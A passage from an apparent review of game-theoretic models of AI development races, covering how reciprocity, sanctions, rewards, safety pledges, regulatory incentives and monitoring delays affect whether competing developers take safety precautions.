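The three strategies leave out a developer that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds this strategy to a much shorter race. Always safe is never an equilibrium in that race, because a developer using the added strategy gets half a step ahead of an always safe rival with one unsafe round, and can then work safely and still win the prize.

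In a long race the prize hardly matters, but this strategy would still cause trouble for the conditionally safe one. When the two meet, they take turns at unsafe work. Each earns 2.4 in one round and 0.6 in the next, an average of 1.5 before accounting for the risk of disaster. Because each is unsafe half of the time, each bears half the disaster risk of a developer that is always unsafe. If unsafe work is never exposed, they do better than two conditionally safe developers, who earn 1 each per round, as long as the risk for an always-unsafe developer is below two-thirds.

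So even where reciprocity beats the always-unsafe strategy, newcomers that begin aggressively may be able to spread among conditionally safe developers. When the risk is above 0.5, the newcomers do not take over, because they do badly against each other. At a risk of 0.55, a large population with only these two strategies would settle at about two conditionally safe developers for every aggressive one, with unsafe work in roughly a third of rounds. Like the recalculated thresholds, these figures follow from the model's round payoffs and do not appear in either paper.

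### Where the model finds too much safety

The disaster risk at which reciprocity spreads can differ from the risk at which the developers are better off safe. Without exposure, two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, so the pairs are equally well off when the disaster risk is 0.5 (2c/b in general). Below that risk, forcing both developers to take precautions would be over-regulation in the model's terms.

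The preprint puts this dividing line at 0.58. Han and colleagues derive it using 2.4, the payoff to an unsafe developer against a safe rival, but by their own matrix they should have used 2, the payoff against an unsafe rival. The value 0.58 is instead the threshold above which a developer whose rival always works safely gains nothing by skipping precautions. The derivation in the revision uses the right payoff. A later formula in the revision still contains the old expression, but this doesn't change the formula's result.

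With the right dividing line and the published matrix, the conditionally safe strategy still spreads at disaster risks between 0.25 and 0.5, although everyone would earn more by working unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that in this part of a long race, policy should encourage risk-taking, and that less monitoring would raise welfare. At lower disaster risks, when the chance of exposure is moderate, they find a similar gap between the strategy that spreads and the one that would earn everyone the most.

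The first gap disappears once a retaliating developer bears its own disaster risk. Its threshold then equals the dividing line, whatever the chance of exposure, so reciprocity spreads exactly where it leaves the developers better off. The second gap remains because it comes from exposure. At an exposure chance of 0.5, always safe beats always unsafe at any disaster risk, yet two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones up to a risk of 0.33. When a developer is found to be unsafe, its rival takes over its customers. The threat of exposure greatly reduces an unsafe developer's earnings when its rival is safe, but reduces them less when both are unsafe, because each picks up some of what the other loses.

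Adding competitors makes the apparent excess of safety larger, because the market stays the same size while each developer has to pay for its own precautions. With the example's numbers and no exposure, the dividing line rises to 0.75 for three developers, and for four, precautions use up everything they earn. The published threshold for reciprocity stays at 0.25. Much of this follows from assuming a fixed market. Adding developers would discourage precautions less if safer products attracted more customers or if developers could share the cost of safety research.

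A more serious limitation is that welfare in the model means the developers' average earnings. Even the version with shared disasters counts only losses to other competitors. If a disaster costs people outside the race as much as it costs the developer that causes it, then without exposure, universal safety is better above a disaster risk of 0.25, which is where reciprocity begins to spread in the published model. If the outside harm is four times the developer's own loss, that threshold falls to 0.1. The case for encouraging risk-taking in a long race therefore depends on disasters hurting mainly the developers that cause them. When most of the harm falls on others, the same payoffs imply that reciprocity between developers produces too little safety.

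## Evolutionary models of a short race, and the sanctions, rewards and pledges added to them

In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing to average earnings. If supremacy takes 100 steps instead of a million, the same prize of 10,000 adds 100 per round of a safe race, far more than the 4 a round the market still yields or the 1 that precautions still cost. Han and colleagues found that reciprocity makes no difference to whether safety spreads in such a race.

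The table shows how much of the prize each developer earns per round, before accounting for the risk of disaster, when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer always unsafe | 150 | 75 |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and take 5,000 each. An unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize if its rival is safe, or half if its rival is also unsafe.

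### How the unsafe developer wins

When a conditionally safe developer meets an always unsafe one, it completes one step in the first round while its rival completes one and a half. It then drops its precautions and matches its rival's speed, but it stays half a step behind and loses the whole prize. Its retaliation cuts the rival's market income from 2.4 to 2 a round, a small loss compared with the average of 150 a round that the rival gets from the prize. The conditionally safe strategy therefore does no better against unsafe developers than the always safe one.

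Two boundaries follow from these payoffs. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Either safe strategy is risk-dominant over always unsafe, and so tends to spread, when

B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + sB/(2W)], which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the boundaries at disaster risks of 0.33 and 0.78 divide races into three zones. Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and also earns the developers the most. Above 0.78, the same is true of safe work. In the dilemma zone between them, the developers would all earn more by working safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues' simulated population spends 81 percent of its time in the always-unsafe state at a risk of 0.75, just inside this zone, and almost none at 0.9. If skipping precautions tripled a developer's speed, the dilemma zone would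 run from 0.67 to 0.89.

More competitors widen the zone, because a single unsafe developer can deprive all the safe ones of the prize. With N teams, the lower boundary stays the same and the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams and s = 1.5, the upper boundary is about 0.94. Han and colleagues also infer that announcements of imminent artificial general intelligence could make developers less careful by persuading them that the race is short.

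### Two assumptions behind the zones

In this model, a lead of half a step in 100 is enough to win the whole prize. If two developers that finished this close together shared the prize instead, and the conditionally safe one bore the disaster risk of its own unsafe rounds, the payoffs imply that the conditionally safe strategy would spread at any risk above 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma zone. Han and colleagues do not consider this case. It suggests that reciprocity fails because the victim can never win back what it lost in the first round, rather than because it lacks time to retaliate, as the race lasts 67 rounds. A half-step lead might well be decisive if the first developer to finish can shut the others out, but not if they can launch a similar system a week later.

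Reciprocity also does better in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where the loser escapes the disaster. But there too, unsafe work does best when the risk is low.

The low-risk zone also depends on the assumption that developers compare earnings per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but reach it sooner, so they earn 50 percent more per round. If developers compared their earnings over the whole race, safety would be better for the pair at any disaster risk above about 1 percent, and the dilemma zone would run from there to about 66 percent. Han and colleagues warn of over-regulation in the low-risk zone, so their warning depends on this assumption too. Counting per round is reasonable if the winner can go straight on to another race as valuable as the last, or if society gains from having the technology earlier.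 Without some such benefit from speed, there is almost no risk of over-regulation in this short race.

### Exposure that costs the prize

Neither boundary here depends on public exposure, which helps safety in a long race, because an exposed unsafe developer loses only that round's market income. Even if it were exposed in every round, the developer would lose just 2.4 of the 152.4 it earns per round against a safe rival.

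The outcome changes if exposure also costs the developer the prize. As a separate calculation from Han and colleagues' payoffs, suppose that an unsafe developer has a probability q of exposure at some point in the race, and that nobody collects a prize forfeited in this way. Safety then spreads when

q > 1 − 1/(3s(1 − p_r)).

With s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.5, the chance of exposure, q, must exceed 0.56 to deter unsafe work. If the forfeited prize went to the rival, a chance of one in three would be enough. Over 67 rounds, a 56 percent chance of exposure requires only about a 1.2 percent chance in each round, so a regulator that usually misses unsafe work could still deter it. However, the evidence would have to be very good, because an inspector who wrongly accused safe developers in 1 percent of rounds would disqualify 63 percent of them within 100 rounds. The regulator must also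 be able to take the prize away, which may be impossible if the technology has made the winner more powerful than the regulator.

Sharing the prize would not require inspecting safety work, because outsiders would need to observe only who had won and how much. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models mostly assume that the winner takes everything, and mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits widely. If a similar arrangement gave the loser of the short race half the prize, safety would spread at any risk above 0.33.

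### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Speed decides the short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who can change each other's speed. A sanctioning developer always works safely. After seeing a rival work unsafely, it slows the rival down in the next round but loses some speed itself. In practice this could mean reporting the rival to the authorities or the press, or refusing to share research with it.

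The next table uses their payoffs for a race with s = 1.5. Its last column gives the disaster risk above which sanctioning developers are risk-dominant over those that are always unsafe.

| Speed the sanctioner gives up | Speed the unsafe rival loses | Resulting speeds (sanctioner, rival) | Risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.60 |
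| 1.5 | 1.5 | both stop | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7, 0.5 | none |

Sanctions can work here even when they hurt the sanctioner as much as the target. If a sanction stops both developers, the unsafe one never reaches the prize, and that alone removes the dilemma zone. In most models of social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only when it hurts the punisher much less than the target.

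The last row shows the drawback of a sanction that greatly harms its target but barely harms the developer imposing it. The safe developer wins the race, so safe development spreads even where the risk is close to zero and, by the model's measure, everyone would do better without precautions. As with reciprocity in the long race, the population can also drift towards safe developers that never sanction anyone, which lets unsafe ones return.

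Rewards work the other way round. A rewarding developer gives up some of its own speed to make a safe rival faster, for example by lending staff or sharing knowledge. This strategy is risk-dominant over always unsafe when

p_r > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3s),

so it helps only if the rival gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the rival gains 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But a safe developer that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that gives, so rewarding developers stay rare. They still reduce unsafe work, because they can displace unsafe developers before the other safe ones displace them.

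Han and colleagues find that sanctions usually reduce unsafe work at least as well as rewards, but that rewards never cause over-regulation. They therefore recommend rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and sanctions once it is clearly high. But rewards are harmless partly because they are weak. At low risk, developers that accept help without giving any soon replace those that give rewards, and then lose to unsafe developers. Helping a safe developer move faster also brings powerful AI closer, a drawback that the model leaves out.

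A regulator faces a similar choice between penalties and subsidies in a market without a race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other firms, which bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. Audits and fines increase spending on safety without public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. Subsidies raise safety spending and profits, but the regulator has to pay for them.

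Sanctions or rewards between rivals work as modelled only if each developer knows without error what the other did in the previous round. In the model, only safe developers interfere with rivals, and they sanction only real offences. Han and colleagues acknowledge that real companies might also slow a rival down just to get ahead, for instance with a cyberattack. A false accusation could serve the same purpose.

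### Pledges with sanctions for those who break them

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe work only where the risk is high, but the risk of a new technology is seldom known in time. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting developers choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Before the race, each of the two developers decides whether to pledge to work safely. The pledge binds only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks a binding pledge can face a sanction.

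The model has five strategies. The first is to refuse to pledge and work unsafely, which Han and colleagues call honest unsafe behaviour. The second is to pledge safety but work unsafely anyway. The third is to work safely without ever pledging. Developers using either of the last two strategies pledge, then work safely if the rival also pledges and unsafely if it refuses. Only one of these two strategies includes sanctioning rivals that break their pledge, which lowers the developer's own payoff.

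Pledging avoids over-regulation because the honest unsafe developer is free to carry on. When a developer that keeps its pledges meets one that refuses, both work unsafely from the first round, finish together and share the prize. Leaving aside the cost of pledging and the risk of cheats, the pledging strategy is risk-dominant over honest unsafe work when

50 + 75(1 − p_r) > 150(1 − p_r), or p_r > 0.33.

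This is the same boundary above which safety is better for both developers. A developer using the conditionally safe strategy learns a rival's intentions one round too late, when it is already half a step behind, whereas a rival's refusal to pledge reveals them before the race begins.

The simulations broadly follow this pattern. Honest unsafe developers dominate at low risk, pledge-keepers that sanction cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that work safely without pledging dominate at high risk. This holds whether sanctioning reduces the sanctioner's speed by 0.3 and the cheat's by 1, or reduces both by 1. In the second case some cheats survive, because a developer that has to stop to slow a cheat down still loses the race. Results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanctions, though they weaken in the dilemma zone if the sanction reduces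 the cheat's speed by only 0.5 instead of 1. According to a review by Han (2022), *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, sanctions on all unsafe work reduce it in the dilemma zone but also at low risk, while sanctions for broken pledges reduce it mainly in the dilemma zone.

Pledges therefore need less monitoring than general sanctions do. Everybody must know who has pledged, and a rival or an institution must be able to prove that a pledge has been broken, but nobody has to inspect a developer that refused to pledge. The drawback is that the developers decide when safety is worthwhile. If a disaster harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer responsible, safety becomes better for society above a risk of about 0.17, but the pledge spreads only above 0.33. Han and colleagues also leave pledges among more than two developers to later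 work. If one of five developers refuses to pledge, the other four must either let it win or give up their own precautions.

### A few well-connected developers

In all these models, every developer races against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about a thousand developers, each either always safe or always unsafe, on networks where they compete with and copy only their neighbours. On a grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. On scale-free networks, where most developers have few rivals and a few hubs have very many, unsafe work becomes less common in the dilemma zone but does not disappear.

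A plausible reason is that neighbours copy a successful hub, which then competes mostly with developers like itself. At a disaster risk of 0.5, a safe hub surrounded by safe rivals averages 50 a round from each race, compared with 37.5 for an unsafe hub surrounded by unsafe rivals. The advantage depends on hubs adding up their earnings from many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the benefit of the network largely disappears.

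In the short race, making the best-connected developers (the hubs) permanently safe sharply reduces unsafe work at a risk of 0.5. The effect is smaller at a risk of 0.1, where conditions in the model favour speed. In the long race, making only the largest hub permanently safe is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when conditions in the model favour risk-taking.

A regulator could then monitor a handful of developers and rely on the rest to imitate them. It would have to know which developers are the hubs, and the others would have to see both how a hub works and how well it does. This seems more useful for the many companies that build products with AI than for the few that develop the most advanced models, because those few compete with nearly all of their peers.

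### Regulators need a reason to look

An institution has to detect unsafe work before punishing it, and detection costs money. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, study this problem in a regulatory market, where the government licenses private regulators and every AI company must hire one. A good regulator catches 60 percent of unsafe companies but costs 1 unit more to run than a poor one, which catches none. Companies know which kind they face before they choose whether to work safely. A company that is caught must slow to half the safe speed, so in this model being caught does put the prize at risk.

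The government can pay the regulator 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty. Or it can pay 1.2 for every company overseen and take the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe work, which they call a vigilant incentive. The table shows what a regulator earns per company under each scheme.

| | Companies always safe | Companies always unsafe | Companies safe only under a good regulator |
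|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator, bounty | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Poor regulator, bounty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good regulator, vigilant incentive | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Poor regulator, vigilant incentive | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes most of the dilemma zone. A good regulator deters unsafe work there, so it catches nobody and collects no bounty. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and companies go back to working unsafely. The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence itself, so a good regulator does better than a poor one as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being good, which is 1 here. If poor regulators sometimes caught unsafe companies too, the payment would have to be larger.

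Even so, the vigilant incentive can undermine itself. If companies come to work safely whatever the regulator does, a poor regulator earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Regulators' standards then slip until some companies notice and start skipping precautions again.

Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 0.6 is best, because a higher rate would also deter unsafe work in cases where developers are better off working unsafely. They prefer the regulatory market to direct government regulation for the same reason. A government regulator with the same detection rate eliminates the dilemma zone but keeps enforcing precautions when risk is low. Private regulators would give up in that case because they could not deter enough companies to be paid.

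This preference depends heavily on how Bova and colleagues average their results. They give equal weight to every disaster risk from 0 to 1 and every speed advantage from 1 to 5. By the formula for the lower boundary, unsafe work is better for the developers in about 60 percent of that range, and the dilemma zone covers only about 27 percent. Someone who thought high risks more likely would worry less about over-regulation. Bova and colleagues also find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough.

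Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add the people who use AI. Users decide whether to adopt a system, its creator decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. The regulator is funded only if users adopt the system. In the basic version, it gets that money whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcement is never worth the cost, however heavily the law would punish creators. Users then adopt AI without protection if unsafe systems are still of some use, and reject it if unsafe systems do more harm than good.

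A reward for catching unsafe creators can start a cycle similar to the one under Bova and colleagues' bounty. Regulators enforce the rules, creators comply, and regulators stop because there is nobody left to catch. The cycle can end if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, since a negligent regulator then loses its funding. In Alalawi and colleagues' main example, funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, so a regulator with a good reputation gains 3.5 when everyone complies. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 and stops enforcing the rules. Cautious users may then refuse even systems that would have benefited them.

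Both proposals add another party that must be watched. In the regulatory market, the government has to discover what the regulators missed, so it needs some capacity to inspect AI companies itself. In the model with users, the public must be able to tell a diligent regulator from a negligent one. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between companies, so it is more useful for working out how to motivate a regulator than how strict that regulator must be.

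Users might also check creators directly. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and the creators of AI, and defines trust as checking a partner less often. It concludes that unless checking takes few resources, companies will be able to shift more and more risk onto their users. Han's review describes a strategy that requires less checking, in which a player checks its partner every round until it has seen enough cooperation, and only occasionally after that. When checking takes a lot of resources, this strategy does better than tit-for-tat, which requires a check every round.

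### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

Most of these schemes need an authority that can punish, and none exists above rival states. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary alternative, in which an intermediary would arrange deals between AI companies to share computing power, data and some research. Companies would use the intermediary because it is expensive to find a partner, agree on terms and check compliance alone. Each deal would also speed up the race, so the intermediary would charge a Pigouvian fee, equal to the harm the deal imposes on others, and spend the money on AI safety.

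Kapelko sets the fee at

λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes AI safe to release, τ is the time spent on that research before release, D is the damage from a disaster, k is the factor by which a deal multiplies the companies' value, and μ is the rate at which that value normally grows. The fee rises with the damage and with how much the deal accelerates the race. A company that bypassed the matchmaker would save its half of the fee but lose access to future deals, which Kapelko expects to be worth far more.

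The aim is to close what Kapelko, following a 2025 model by Tan, calls the Suicide Region. In this range of project values, developers release AI for fear of being overtaken, even though they expect the release to do more harm than good. Kapelko proves that the region closes in finite time if deals continue and little enough of the funded research also makes AI more capable. If there is little safety research at the start, doubling the rate of deals shortens the time to closure only by a factor of about 1.4. If too much of the research also improves capabilities, more deals cannot close the region, and Kapelko considers a well-funded matchmaker worse than none. The proof does not rule out a sudden breakthrough before the region closes.

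The larger difficulty is that the fee has to cover the harm and still leave the companies with a profit. With λ = 0.2 a year, five years of safety research and company values that grow by 50 percent a year, Kapelko's formula implies that a deal stops being worthwhile once a disaster would cost more than about 3.4 times the combined value of the two companies. A fee high enough to cover a catastrophe on the scale that motivates the proposal would therefore end the deals and leave the fund empty, while a lower fee would subsidise the race.

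Nobody in this scheme checks whether a company runs its safety tests, but the matchmaker has to detect deals that bypass it, and somebody has to measure how much each research grant also advances AI capabilities. Kapelko wants those measurements, the accounts and the spending decisions to be public, so that companies can leave together if the matchmaker breaks its own rules. But a developer that needs no partners can stay out of the scheme from the start, pay nothing and keep racing.

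## Models of what AI firms know about each other: late detection, trust and capabilities

In the evolutionary models, every developer sees its rival's last move without delay or error. Real companies learn of each other's decisions late, and they may doubt that a rival would ever slow down. They also learn how capable a rival's systems are, which those models leave out. Firms usually find it easier to hold back when they learn promptly what a rival has done, but knowing a rival's capabilities can make them more reckless.

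### Stopping for good while the rival watches

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have.

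Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A little more progress raises a firm's profit by some percentage but puts all its future profits at risk. At some level of technology, the percentage gain to a firm tied with its rival no longer exceeds the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never go beyond this level in any equilibrium. A firm left alone in the race there would want to stop, so either firm can stop knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

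The ceiling can still lie well beyond the point that the firms would choose together. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a growing market according to who is ahead. With a typical set of parameters, two firms that could commit to a common stopping point would choose a technology level of about 1.0. If they could observe each other instantly but could not commit, the leader's final level would be between 1.9 and 3.5, according to Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. Even when observation makes it safe to stop, each firm still gains by taking customers from its rival, although the two firms together gain nothing from the switch.

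A firm that has stopped for good also has no way to punish a rival that continues. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat to do so could support an earlier stop. The ability to resume could also sustain races beyond the ceiling, because a firm would no longer be sure that its rival's stop would last.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay, which averages 1/w if news arrives at rate w. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived. If a firm stops first, its technology stands still while its rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues until the rival finds out.

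Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the trade-off is the same at every date. Progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α = 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate β = 0.25. The firms discount the future at r = 0.1. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while any firm is racing, is λ = 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster ends it. The value of each outcome below is a multiple of a firm's current profit.

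| Course of events | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r = 10 |
| Both race for ever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74 |

If the firm stops first and its rival stops on hearing the news, the value lies between 0.74 and 10, depending on how fast news travels. It exceeds the value of racing for ever when

w > rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

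When news is slower than this, racing forever is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping on its own. Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so an endless race is possible but not certain. When news is faster, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time.

At a rate of 1/15, news takes an average of 15 units of time to arrive, while the race lasts an average of one unit before disaster. The news would arrive before the disaster only about 6 percent of the time. Monitoring this poor can be enough because a stop that the rival copies is worth more than eight times as much as the race. The required rate rises with impatience and with the profit from further progress, and falls as the technology becomes more dangerous.

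Faster news reduces each firm's incentive to let its rival stop first, but does not remove it. With an average delay of 1, stopping first is worth 4.7, while racing on after the rival has stopped, then stopping when the news arrives, is worth 6.9. With an average delay of 0.1, the values are 8.9 and 9.5. Both firms may therefore keep racing for a while past the ceiling.

Neither firm gains by waiting long for the other to stop first. In the example, each firm loses 7.5 per unit of time while both race, so with a delay of 0.1, these losses cancel the advantage of stopping second in less than a tenth of a unit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under mild conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of order 1/w once news is fast enough, where w is the speed of news. Making news ten times faster then shrinks the limit on the overshoot roughly tenfold.

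### Trust, and how faster news can prevent an early stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping were in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops, perhaps because its management doesn't believe in the danger. They call a firm that responds to its incentives rational, and they measure trust by the probability that the rival is rational.

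Two firms could stop early by both stopping at a date that each expects the other to keep, or by one stopping and relying on the other to follow. Either way, if the rival never stops, the firm that does loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 compared with racing, but the possible gain differs between the two arrangements.

If both are expected to stop today, a firm's alternative is to race a little longer and check that the other has really stopped. With an average delay of 2, checking is worth 5.45 against a rational rival, compared with 10 for stopping at once. The firm therefore stops if

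odds × (10 − 5.45) ≥ 0.44,

which means odds of at least 0.10, or about a 9 percent chance that the rival is rational. Going first is worth 3.24 against a rational rival, compared with 1.18 for racing for ever. That requires odds of 0.21, or a chance of about 17 percent.

These two thresholds separate three zones of trust. When trust is below 9 percent in the example, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. In the middle zone, an immediate stop by rational firms is one equilibrium, but an endless race is another, because neither firm will stop alone. When trust is above 17 percent, a firm can gain by stopping first. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability is at most the square of the upper threshold divided by the odds, or about 4 percent at even odds.

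Faster news makes going first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner, so a firm needs less trust to do it. A joint stop then requires more trust, because checking the rival first has become easier. The next table shows the consequences when each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational.

| Average delay of news | Can they stop together? | Can one go first? | Result |
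|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Yes | No | An immediate stop and an endless race are both equilibria |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | No | No | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Less than 0.56 | No | Yes | One firm can lead and the other follow |

Cutting the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore rule out the early stop, and cutting it further to 0.5 would bring it back in another form. This is a reason to be wary of modest improvements in monitoring, but in the example it applies only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. With more trust, better monitoring takes the firms straight from the middle zone to the high one. The improvement also removes only the possibility of an early stop, since firms in the middle zone might have raced anyway.

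The percentages are low because a joint stop is worth so much in this example. If it were worth less, firms would need more trust. Trust and monitoring can't fully replace each other. Even with instant news, no firm goes first if the odds that its rival is rational are below about 0.05. If news is slower than the 1/15 threshold, no firm goes first, however much it trusts its rival.

All of this assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the systems already built stay dangerous, a firm bears much of the risk whether or not it stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firm would then hold back only if the risk were growing, however severe it already was. Firms already facing a high risk would race for longer because they have less future profit to protect.

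### Pacing along a safety threshold

The later model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to change speed at any time and lets the danger outlast a pause. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, so if both firms pause there, the risk remains until the threshold catches up. Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

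Consider the simplest case, in which the hazard has the same value λ anywhere above the threshold. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the values of pacing and racing for ever, as multiples of current profit, are

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Again, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and r is the discount rate. A firm that races instead of pacing adds 1 − g to its speed. If both firms do so, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain from its own. If a firm speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two quantities are the cutoffs for the hazard.

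When the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer racing, and either can secure at least the racing payoff on its own, so no equilibrium keeps them pacing. When the risk is above (1 − g)α, it outweighs what a firm gains from its own extra speed. Pacing is then an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not, if firms respond only to current capabilities and the state of safety. Between the cutoffs, the firms do better by pacing together, but each would race if the other did, so both outcomes are equilibria. Reciprocity matters most in this range, where the firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger strategy, under which each would respond to the other's racing by racing permanently.

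With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Hazards below 0.5 are low only relative to profits. At a hazard of 0.4, a race has a 33 percent chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time, and both firms would still choose to race because they would lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took society's losses into account.

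When one firm is ahead, pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the firm behind races until it draws level, while the leader slows to the speed of safety, or pauses if it is above the threshold. The leader waits only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise, waiting would sacrifice too much growth and prolong the danger too much, so the leader races on. A laggard working at full speed is therefore not breaking the arrangement, and an observer would need to know which firm was ahead to recognise a breach from speed.

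### The lag between internal and deployed models

AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic, for instance, had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. A new model becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates risk only when the firm deploys it.

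A firm that secretly starts racing gains a head start of (1 − g)L before its rival sees anything. It keeps that lead, because the rival can respond only by racing at the same top speed. With a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating becomes

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term is what the cheater earns while its rival's deployed models are still following the agreed pace. The second is what it earns after the rival's response has reached the market. Pacing survives if B(L) is no greater than the value of pacing, which is 0.4 with the numbers above. Solving for the longest tolerable lag gives

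L* = −ln[0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

The table gives the results for several hazards. The third column compares the lag with the average time to disaster in a race. The last column shows how much cheating for the length of the lag would raise the cheater's profit by the time the rival's response reaches the market.

| Hazard λ | Longest lag L* | Share of the average time to disaster | Extra profit from cheating |
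|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No lag works | – | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% | 84% |
| 1 or more | Any lag works | – | – |

Pacing fails when risk is below the lower cutoff and holds when it is above the upper one, however quickly or slowly the firms see each other's models. Monitoring makes a difference only between the cutoffs, where the need for it falls steeply as risk rises. The lags are in the model's units of time, so 0.09 doesn't correspond to any particular number of weeks. The last column is more useful for judging a real delay. Six weeks of secrecy would be harmless if a company could gain little on its rivals in that time, but would make pacing fail if it could gain a lot.

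Shortening the lag widens the range of hazards at which pacing can last. One way to shorten it is to let an outside evaluator work inside the company and report on unreleased models. Faster safety research can also widen this range. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.6. At a hazard of 0.6, firms could then tolerate any lag, whereas before they could tolerate a lag of only 0.09.

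Firms may not choose pacing even where these results show it is possible, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The results also assume that an unreleased model creates no risk, which is doubtful because Maheshwari and colleagues warn that internal use creates its own risks. If a secret sprint put the cheating firm at risk of disaster before earning it any revenue, cheating would be less attractive than in the table, but the public would be in danger sooner.

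In this model, a shorter lag never makes cooperation harder. It can in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm must stop irreversibly and hope that the other follows, and may suspect that the other would race whatever happened. That effect depends on both features. Here the firms start out pacing, so neither has to make such a stop, and neither has that suspicion.

### Knowing what a rival is capable of

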